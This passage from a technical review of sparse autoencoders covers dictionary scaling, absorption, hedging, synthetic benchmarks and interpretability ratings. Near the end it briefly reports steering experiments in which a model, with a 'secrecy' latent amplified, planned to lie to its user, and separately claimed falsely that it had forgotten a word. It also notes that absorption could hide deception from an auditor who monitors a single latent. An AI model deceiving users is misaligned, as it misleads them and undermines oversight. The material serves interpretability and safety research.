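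Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may reflect Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common. If a dictionary covers concepts in order of frequency, doubling the number of live latents would halve the frequency of the rarest concept it covers.

The measurement doesn't isolate the effect of the reconstruction objective, because Claude 3 Sonnet was itself trained on a very similar mixture of text. A rare element might lack a latent because the model barely represents it. But rarity in the model's training can't easily explain every gap, since the model could list all the London boroughs when asked, while the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still contain information about the others, because several broad latents can jointly specify something narrow. For example, a latent for large non-capital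 cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City, but a researcher who searched the list of latents for "New York City" would find no latent for it.

### Latents for words and punctuation

If the objective favours common patterns, many latents should respond to particular words, phrases and formatting. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 latents from a 65,536-latent dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each latent, they collected ten passages, from different documents, on which it fired strongly. A latent passed if at least six of its ten passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could fully explain. Judging was blind to the method that had produced each latent, and only 17.2% passed.

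Some of the other 82.8% may track words or punctuation, while others may have no consistent meaning. But a comparison in the same study suggests that the low pass rate is partly due to the choice of what to reconstruct. An autoencoder with the same budget, trained to reconstruct the average activation over a passage instead of the activation at each token, had a pass rate of 34.8%. Averaging dilutes a feature present on one word but preserves one that lasts for the whole passage.

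### What stays unexplained

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow but seems to level off above zero. If the remaining error came only from features too rare or too small to have a latent yet, larger dictionaries should keep reducing it.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the reconstruction error of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If a feature has no latent, it leaves an error along its own direction, in proportion to its strength, so a linear function of the activation should predict much of that error. Such a function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, typically about half. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it consisted of missing features.

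When L0 stayed the same, the remaining, nonlinear part of the error was roughly constant in the middle layers even as the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude. Adding latents may therefore never remove it. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate barely reduced it either. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its data unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.

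This part of the error also affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much they restored. Larger dictionaries did worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are not noise spread evenly across the text.

### What the sparsity term adds

The sparsity penalty makes small features even less worthwhile. Suppose a feature always has size $s$ when it is active. Without a latent, it adds $s^2$ to the loss on each such input. With a latent of its own, and the shrinkage described earlier, it adds $\lambda s-\lambda^2/4$. For $s>\lambda/2$, the average saving from having the latent is therefore

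$$p\left(s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A feature smaller than $\lambda/2$ is not assigned a latent, no matter how common it is. In a TopK autoencoder, a small feature has to displace a larger one to be among the *k* active latents.

The penalty also changes how an autoencoder represents hierarchical features. Let $a_S$ and $a_{\text{short}}$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "starts with S" and "the word *short*". The word "short" always activates both features, so if each has strength 1, the activation is $a_S+a_{\text{short}}$. A person would want two latents to fire, one for each feature, but a single latent in the merged direction $(a_S+a_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$ can reconstruct the same activation, as with the "blue square" latent described earlier. The L0 then falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, with no change in the squared error.

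Combining colours and shapes takes extra latents, but here two are still enough. An encoder with the templates $a_S-a_{\text{short}}$ and $\sqrt2\,a_{\text{short}}$ produces the values 1 and 0 for an ordinary word starting with S, and 0 and $\sqrt2$ for "short". The general latent still has exactly the right decoder direction, but it does not activate on "short", which it should detect. This failure, called absorption, lowers the loss even though every feature is linear and sparse and has a latent available.

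### Absorption in language models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first produced the effect in artificial data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this case.

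They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using hundreds of public autoencoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Spelling makes a good test because the correct answers are known. They showed the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, to detect that first letter from the activation at the word. They then found the latent whose template was most similar to each probe. No autoencoder's latents were as accurate as the probes.

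In one dictionary, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It missed "short", although a probe for words starting with S classified it correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which is specific to forms of "short", fired instead. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 usually did on other words. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually did.

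An intervention confirmed that the model was using the probe's "starts with S" direction for the word "short". Setting latent 1085 to zero on this word reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. But when the researchers first deleted the part of latent 1085 that lay along that direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents and in those with lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents didn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominated. First letters are an unusually clean hierarchy, and the study doesn't measure how often absorption affects more abstract concepts. A latent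 for deception could also lose some of its cases to a narrower latent for one kind of lie, and an auditor who monitored only the general latent would miss them.

### When there are too few latents

Absorption requires one latent for the general feature and another for the specific feature. When there is room for only one latent, squared error causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call *hedging* in *Feature Hedging*. The latent points mainly along one feature but includes some of the other.

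A reconstruction objective can favour a latent that mixes two features over one that represents a single feature perfectly. Suppose that "dog" is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with "poodle" on another 10%. Both features always have size 1, and their directions are at right angles. A single latent that represents "dog" perfectly and ignores "poodle" has an average squared error of 0.1. A latent that points along $a_{\text{dog}}+0.3\,a_{\text{poodle}}$ reconstructs neither feature exactly, but its average error is only about 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because "poodle" never appears without "dog", so the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

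A latent can mix features even without a strict hierarchy between them. In the same study's artificial data, a latent for one feature also included a positive component of a second feature that tended to occur with the first, unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative component of the second. In these two cases, the autoencoder learned both features correctly when it had enough latents for them.

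Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and checking whether the directions of the old latents shifted along those of the new ones. If the old latents had included parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features had their own latents. The researchers compared each shift with the shift expected for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in small dictionaries but persisted at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute in the code for such links.

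Choosing the size of a dictionary therefore involves a trade-off, since a larger one has less hedging but more absorption. Some designs try to balance the two, but both problems remain.

### When too few latents may fire

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still learn the wrong directions if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with artificial activations made from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features that tended to occur together or to exclude one another.

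The low-L0 autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that the researchers built from the true features, with the same L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. The low-L0 autoencoder had therefore not simply failed to train properly. The one built from the true features could use only five latents, so it had to leave out about half of the features present, while the mixed latents each captured a bit of several. In a smaller example with five features, the researchers started training from the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved the latents away from the correct directions. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error.

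This undermines a standard way of comparing autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error. Such a plot could make a method that found exactly the right features look worse than other methods.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 in language models by training dictionaries with a range of L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested how well small groups of latents could detect known concepts in over 100 tasks, and performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. In a quick search of public dictionaries, they found that L0 values below 100 were very common, even for large models.

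However, different concepts may need different L0s. In the first-letter experiments, the cleanest latents came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The two studies used different types of autoencoder and different tasks. But even within one dictionary with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents fired too often and others too rarely.

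### Low-level features that the network uses

A latent for punctuation or a first letter may be dull without being an artefact. A language model predicts tokens, so it needs to track spelling, syntax and position. The "starts with S" direction affected the model's answers, so a dictionary without it would describe the network less accurately.

The same may be true of latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, which researchers often suspect are by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct one direction in the activations. When they removed the space spanned by these latents and trained a new autoencoder, few new ones appeared, which suggests they come from the activations rather than a quirk of training. The latents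 mostly tracked structure in the early layers, semantic content in the middle layers and the upcoming output in the last.

Even the massive activations have a function. They draw the attention mechanism to certain tokens, and Delisle and Tan cite earlier work which found that removing the weights that create them can severely damage a model. Squared error can therefore lead an autoencoder to features the network uses. The bias is mainly a problem for coverage, because equally real features can be too rare or too small to get a latent.

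### Reaching rarer features

One remedy is to train larger dictionaries. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet reached steadily rarer concepts as they grew. The two larger ones had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The amount of training data may also have to grow in step with the dictionary, if an autoencoder needs a certain number of examples of each concept to learn it.

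The loss formula suggests that training on text where rare concepts appear more often should help capture them with less compute. If a concept appears on one token in a million in general text but on one in a thousand in a chosen collection, leaving it out adds a thousand times as much to the loss. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, took a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for the model Gemma 2B and trained it further on physics text. They started from a sample of 9,200 tokens and used a search system to find 13.9 million tokens of related text. To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. The specialised dictionary's lists included a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than those of a dictionary given the same extra training on general text.

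In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents with specialised dictionaries raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group it classified least accurately. Choosing which latents to remove required labelled examples in which gender and profession did not go together.

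In both experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. A search for related text needs a few examples. An auditor may have examples of known kinds of deception, but not of behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

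## Experiments in which the true features are known

Researchers studied absorption and hedging in artificial data, where they could compare each latent with the features they had built in. The same method can measure how many features an autoencoder finds, if researchers train it without using the features and then count how many its latents match. The features to match can be those used to generate the activations, the known hidden state of a network's task (such as the position of the pieces in chess), or concepts that people have labeled in the data. Researchers can be most certain of the features in generated activations, but these activations may not resemble real ones. Labeled data lets researchers study networks that people use, but those networks may not represent the labeled concepts.

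### Random, independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each with its own random direction. About 20 features were active in each sample, with strengths near 1. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values, which nobody can ensure for a real network. The researchers tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

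To measure recovery, they compared each true feature $f_i$ with the most similar decoder direction $d_j$:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i)=\max_j \frac{f_i\cdot d_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

This is the cosine similarity to the nearest latent, and a value above 0.8 is unlikely to occur by chance. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, and the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.34.

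In the first experiment, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any of its latents. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also reconstructed the activations fairly well but recovered almost none of the features. Since TopK found the features, the activations must have contained enough information to determine them, and the other designs learned different solutions.

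Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternatives. This is plausible but a little surprising, because the number of active features varied from sample to sample, which should have suited BatchTopK's more flexible limit. Such a small change in design made the difference between almost complete success and almost complete failure, so the outcome may also depend on details of the set-up.

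The second experiment used more realistic feature frequencies. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. They found almost only the most frequent features, as expected, because leaving out a rare feature adds little to the reconstruction error. Matryoshka found a few more moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

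These percentages weight every feature equally, however rare. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK's result is therefore good for describing typical activations but poor for compiling a complete list of features.

The features in this data are also very crowded. Even if an encoder had exactly the right templates, the template for an absent feature would pick up interference of about 0.1 from each of the 20 active features, giving a total with a standard deviation of about $0.1\times\sqrt{20}\approx 0.45$. A present feature typically gives a value of 1, which is only 2.2 standard deviations above zero. By this estimate, about 40 of the roughly 3,180 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical present one. Nobody knows whether real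 activations are this crowded.

### Features that depend on one another

The features in those experiments were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. *SynthSAEBench* generates data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at once, as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Features in different trees can also be correlated. Interference between features is lower than in Korznikov and colleagues' data, at about 0.2 times a typical feature's strength, so inactive features seldom look active.

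The cosine measure cannot detect absorption, because an absorbed latent can keep the right decoder direction. *SynthSAEBench* therefore also computes an F1 score for whether each latent fires on the same samples as its closest feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests benchmarks designed for language models against both kinds of score on this data.

The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features far more accurately, with an average F1 of 0.974. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but produced more false positives.

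The F1 of 0.88 and the 7% to 9% recovery rate measure different things. Korznikov and colleagues divided by the number of true features, while the 0.88 is an average over the autoencoder's 4,096 latents. At least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, so missing them does not lower the score. The benchmark's designers kept the dictionary small on purpose, because they expect dictionaries for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. Some of the errors therefore come from hedging, which a small dictionary encourages.

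The benchmark also helps explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct well with poor latents. The design that explained the most variance, *matching pursuit*, picks one latent, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next to fit what remains. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, this design explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. It had apparently learned to improve its reconstructions by using accidental overlaps between directions. Strengthening the correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, with explained variance rising and F1 falling slightly.

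*SynthSAEBench* presents its data as a best case, because every feature really is a direction, and argues that a method that fails on them has little hope on a language model. The results do show that autoencoders can fail even without nonlinear features. But the data are a best case only in that respect. The paper acknowledges that the number of features, their correlations and how much they overlap are guesses, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. These guesses matter for comparing autoencoder designs. Matryoshka had the best latents on *SynthSAEBench* but was among the designs that recovered almost nothing from Korznikov and colleagues' data, where all features are equally common.

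### Networks that track a game board

Models trained on board games provide real activations whose contents are partly known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models had seen only lists of moves, yet linear probes can read the position of nearly every piece from their activations. Earlier studies had also changed a model's next move by editing its internal representation of the board, so these networks both represent the board and use it.

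Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and checked them against facts such as "there is a knight on f3". There were 768 of these facts for chess (64 squares times 12 types of piece) and 128 for Othello. They used two scores:

- **Coverage** takes the single latent that best detects each fact and averages these latents' F1 scores.
- **Board reconstruction** first uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a fact is true whenever any of its latents fires, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board.

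The best scores were as follows.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for networks with random weights show that the autoencoders were finding something the networks had learned. The gap between the two scores on trained networks suggests that the autoencoders may have split single facts among several latents. Suppose that four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no others. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, which gives an F1, and therefore a coverage score for this fact, of 0.4. Together they detect the knight every time, so board reconstruction for this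 fact is perfect. An autoencoder can therefore preserve most of the information about a board without having one latent for each fact. Someone who found only one of the four latents and labelled it "knight on f3" would miss three quarters of the positions with a knight there.

Some latents matched more abstract ideas. One fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces were on the board. Many others tracked only surface properties of the input, such as particular tokens. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

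The type of autoencoder matters a great deal here too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types on an Othello model, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 between 184 and 260. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, while a linear probe classified squares with about 99% accuracy. Any single figure for how much of the board autoencoders find therefore applies only to one design with one set of settings.

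A board game is an unusually clean test because every fact about the board is clear-cut, researchers can list all of these facts, and predicting legal moves requires most of them. But their list includes only the features they thought of. If a latent for a useful combination of pieces replaces latents for single pieces, coverage could fall even though the network might well use that combination.

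### Formal languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained language models on text generated from three grammars: correctly nested brackets of two kinds, a language of expressions, and a simplified version of English. Because the grammars define the text's structure, researchers can work out each token's grammatical role and check whether any latent tracks it.

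Menon and colleagues found that several latents tracked properties of the input, but the results depended strongly on the autoencoder's settings. They also found that latents that correlated with a property did not always affect the model's computation. Knowing the true structure of the data is therefore not enough to know what the network does with it. Menon and colleagues argue that training should reward latents for having causal effects.

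### A known circuit in GPT-2

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out which information a language model uses and where. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the small version of GPT-2 correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier work traced this prediction to a group of attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). Some detect which name occurs twice and where, and others use this information to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one.

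Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used this circuit as an answer key in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They then built a supervised dictionary in which the direction for "the repeated name is John", for example, is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences.

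This dictionary reconstructed the activations well from only three directions at a time. It also allowed precise edits to attributes. The researchers changed an attribute by subtracting one direction and adding another. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a sentence that really had the new attribute. So a good sparse dictionary exists for this task, and the question is whether an autoencoder can find one without labels.

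For each sentence, an algorithm could choose whichever latents brought the activation closest to the target, so an autoencoder could succeed even if it did not divide the information into the same three attributes. Editing the latents of autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to be copied, but it took more changes and worked less well than editing with the supervised dictionary. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and did about as well as autoencoders trained on the task sentences with decoder directions fixed at random values.

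Many latents were nonetheless meaningful. Makelov and colleagues took the autoencoders trained on the task and removed every latent that did not match some attribute or combination of attributes with an F1 of at least 0.6. The model often kept much of its ability, so the interpretable latents carried information that it used. The poor results for control may be partly due to the autoencoders, which the researchers did not tune exhaustively and which used the original ReLU design.

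One of the heads that copy names uses both the repeated name and the other name, and deleting either from its activations affects the model's answer about equally. But across a wide range of settings, autoencoders learned latents for many of the other names and few of the repeated ones. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the directions for the other names, latents for the repeated names began to appear, and more appeared as the directions shrank further. This is direct evidence that training on squared error can cause an autoencoder to miss a feature the network relies on when another feature is only slightly larger. The researchers call this *feature occlusion*.

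### Protein models and biological databases

The examples so far use artificial data, small networks or a narrow task. In biology, researchers can compare models trained on real sequences with large collections of expert labels. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They used its smallest version, which has 320 neurons per layer, and gave each autoencoder about 10,000 latents. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations that includes binding sites and structural motifs.

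Latents in a single layer matched up to 143 of the 433 concepts (33%), while individual neurons matched at most 15 (about 3.5%). A match required an F1 above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The autoencoder had about 30 times as many latents as the layer had neurons, so it had more chances to match a concept by accident. But when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained the same kind of autoencoder, that autoencoder matched none of these concepts, though it had hundreds of latents for particular amino acids, which are the model's tokens. The biological matches therefore depended on what the model had learned, but latents for simple properties of the input could appear without that learning.

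The 33% figure depends on the scoring rule. Some concepts cover a stretch of several hundred amino acids, called a domain, while a latent may fire on only a few of them. One latent fired on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. Its recall was 0.011 when counted in the usual way, but Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1. This rule is reasonable for testing whether a latent recognises a type of domain, but a match does not mean that the latent marks where the domain begins and ends. The threshold is also fairly lenient, because a latent that finds every domain reaches an F1 of 0.5 even if two thirds of the amino acids it fires on lie outside them.

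The result for the other 67% of concepts is harder to interpret. The smallest ESM-2 may not represent some of them, or may represent them in a form that no single latent captures. Comparing the latents with probes for each concept would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for board games.

Database labels are also little help in judging latents that match none of them. Across the model's layers, fewer than 20% of latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Some of the rest may be meaningless, but others may correspond to biology that the database does not include. Simon and Zou found a group of latents with no matching label that all responded to glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. When a latent fires on an unlabelled protein, the latent may be wrong or the database may be missing an annotation. Simon and Zou used latents to suggest annotations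 to add. Counting matches requires a list of known concepts, but a method that could find only those concepts would be of limited use for discovery.

### Images with annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did a similar comparison for CLIP and DINOv2, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. They used photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They matched each concept either with the best single latent or with a small group of latents, which counted as active when any of them fired.

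Larger dictionaries offer more chances for accidental matches, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than untrained ones, and groups of latents scored higher than single latents. For everyday scenes, groups of up to ten latents from Matryoshka autoencoders had an average F1 about 0.34 above the untrained baseline when the dictionary had 256 latents, and 0.40 above it when the dictionary had 2,048. On the bird attributes, every design scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

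There were several kinds of mistakes. Few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none appeared in the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to this attribute. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds but did not distinguish the upper parts from the lower. A latent matched to "sports ball" fired on tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. In other cases the annotations were wrong, which lowers the score of a latent that detects the right pattern.

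In the tennis example, matching labels is not enough because rackets, courts and balls occur together, so a latent for one will partly match the label for another. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, by changing one attribute of a bird or removing one kind of object from a scene. A latent that detects balls should switch off when the ball is removed and the court remains. After filtering out failed edits, the researchers had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

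Matched latents from trained autoencoders tended to respond to edits in the right direction, while those from untrained ones barely responded. But a better match did not guarantee a better response. For TopK autoencoders trained on the birds, matching improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, how well groups of latents matched the labels was almost uncorrelated with how well they responded. Some of the apparent gains from larger dictionaries therefore probably came from latents for things that merely accompany the labelled concept.

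These edits can show that a latent follows the ball and not the court, but not whether the network relies on that latent.

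## Interpretability ratings and random controls

Researchers have no ground truth for most of what a large language model represents, so they usually judge a dictionary by whether a person or another language model can describe what its latents respond to. Latents have scored well on such ratings since 2023, but in some tests latents from networks with random weights have scored about as well.

### How researchers rate a latent

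The simplest method is to run a large amount of text through the network, find the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This can make a latent seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept until someone examines their weaker activations. When they rated latents, they therefore divided each latent's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into equal intervals and sampled passages from every interval.

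A latent for Arabic script in their one-layer language model illustrates the problem. When its value was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but only 25% were when it was barely active. Over all the tokens on which it fired, the figure was 81%, far above Arabic script's 0.13% share of the training text. Weak activations affect this network's output less, so the label may be a fair summary of what the latent mostly does. But if someone treated any value above zero as a sign of Arabic script, up to a fifth of the detections would be false.

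Reading passages by hand is too slow for dictionaries with thousands or millions of latents, so researchers have automated it in three steps. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description. Using only this description, a model then predicts where the latent will fire in new passages. Finally, a program computes the *automated interpretability score* by comparing the predictions with the latent's real values.

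Researchers differ in what they ask the second model to predict. Bricken and colleagues asked for the latent's strength at each of 540 tokens and correlated the predictions with the true strengths. Korznikov and colleagues asked only whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. They used 50 passages where it does and 50 random ones where it doesn't, and scored the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5.

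Descriptions that are too broad can still score well on a test with equal numbers of passages where the latent fires and passages where it doesn't. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, and its description fits all of these but also 2% of the others. A model using the description would correctly label all 50 positive passages in the test and, on average, 49 of the 50 negative ones, for a score of 0.99. But in a million ordinary passages, the description would fit the 100 on which the latent fires and about 20,000 others.

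Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An early automated method gave a high score to a description that was too broad, covering every use of "stop". They expect such errors to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting the test passages to match how often each latent really fires. Many latents' scores then dropped to nearly zero, because almost all the weight fell on passages where the latent did not fire, and even a few false positives there lowered a score sharply. The same weighting can also give a description a high score for predicting that the latent almost never fires. An automated score therefore depends heavily on the choice of test passages, and scores from different studies are hard to compare.

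### The first dictionaries for language models

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. One team member rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale ran to 14 points and covered the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, how well the passages fitted it, and whether the latent made suitable next tokens more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

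This was a small test with a single rater, who had also worked on the project. It covered 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, and excluded 460 latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, if at all. But the result did not depend only on one person's judgement. Given a latent's description, a language model could identify the tokens that the latent made more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The latents were trained without using the network's output, so this is evidence that the network uses many of them in ways that fit their descriptions.

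Bricken and colleagues also intervened on individual latents. Subtracting the Arabic latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed value, the network generated text that matched its description. They also trained a second network from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated with the Arabic latent's at 0.91.

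A one-layer network is an easy case, partly because a latent affects the network's output almost linearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published at about the same time, found interpretable latents in networks with several layers. Bricken and colleagues saw this result as a sign that the method might work on somewhat larger models.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

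Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their best-known latent fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It fired on a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and invalid input to a function, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code, while lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

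To check such labels, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the labels fit about 1,000 activations for each of four latents. The strong activations all fit well, and the weak ones less so. The researchers chose these four latents for being easy to interpret, so the result doesn't generalize to a typical latent, although a random sample of 100 latents scored better than 100 random neurons. They also found it hard to measure the opposite error, in which a latent doesn't activate when its concept is present. Absorption produces this kind of error, so a latent could pass all these checks and still miss many instances of its concept.

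Some of the latents seemed relevant to safety, including ones for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, flattery, secrecy, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. Several had matching effects on the model. Raising the latent for security flaws led it to write code with a memory bug, and raising the one for secrecy led it to plan to lie to the user. In another test, the researchers told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before this answer. When they raised that latent to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

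Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any of the latents was useful for safety. Any broad range of training text will include material about lies and weapons, so latents for these topics are unsurprising, and a model can represent lying without telling lies. In the steering experiments, the researchers set latents to values far above any that occur in normal use. The results therefore show that a direction can influence the output in a way that fits its label, but not what the network does with that direction at ordinary strengths.

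Removing a latent while the model processes an ordinary prompt is better evidence of what the network uses. The researchers gave the model a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are sensible steps towards the answer. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the most active latents may not be the ones that matter for the answer.

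Gao and colleagues measured quality without relying on a language model's ratings. In GPT-2 small, they removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the possible next tokens. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of these tokens, while removing a single entry of the activation vector affected about 60%. They also wrote a simple text pattern for each latent, such as a short phrase with gaps, and replaced the latent's values with those the pattern predicted. This test is strict because a pattern that is too broad or too narrow gives the network wrong values. The patterns explained more of the network's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens could.

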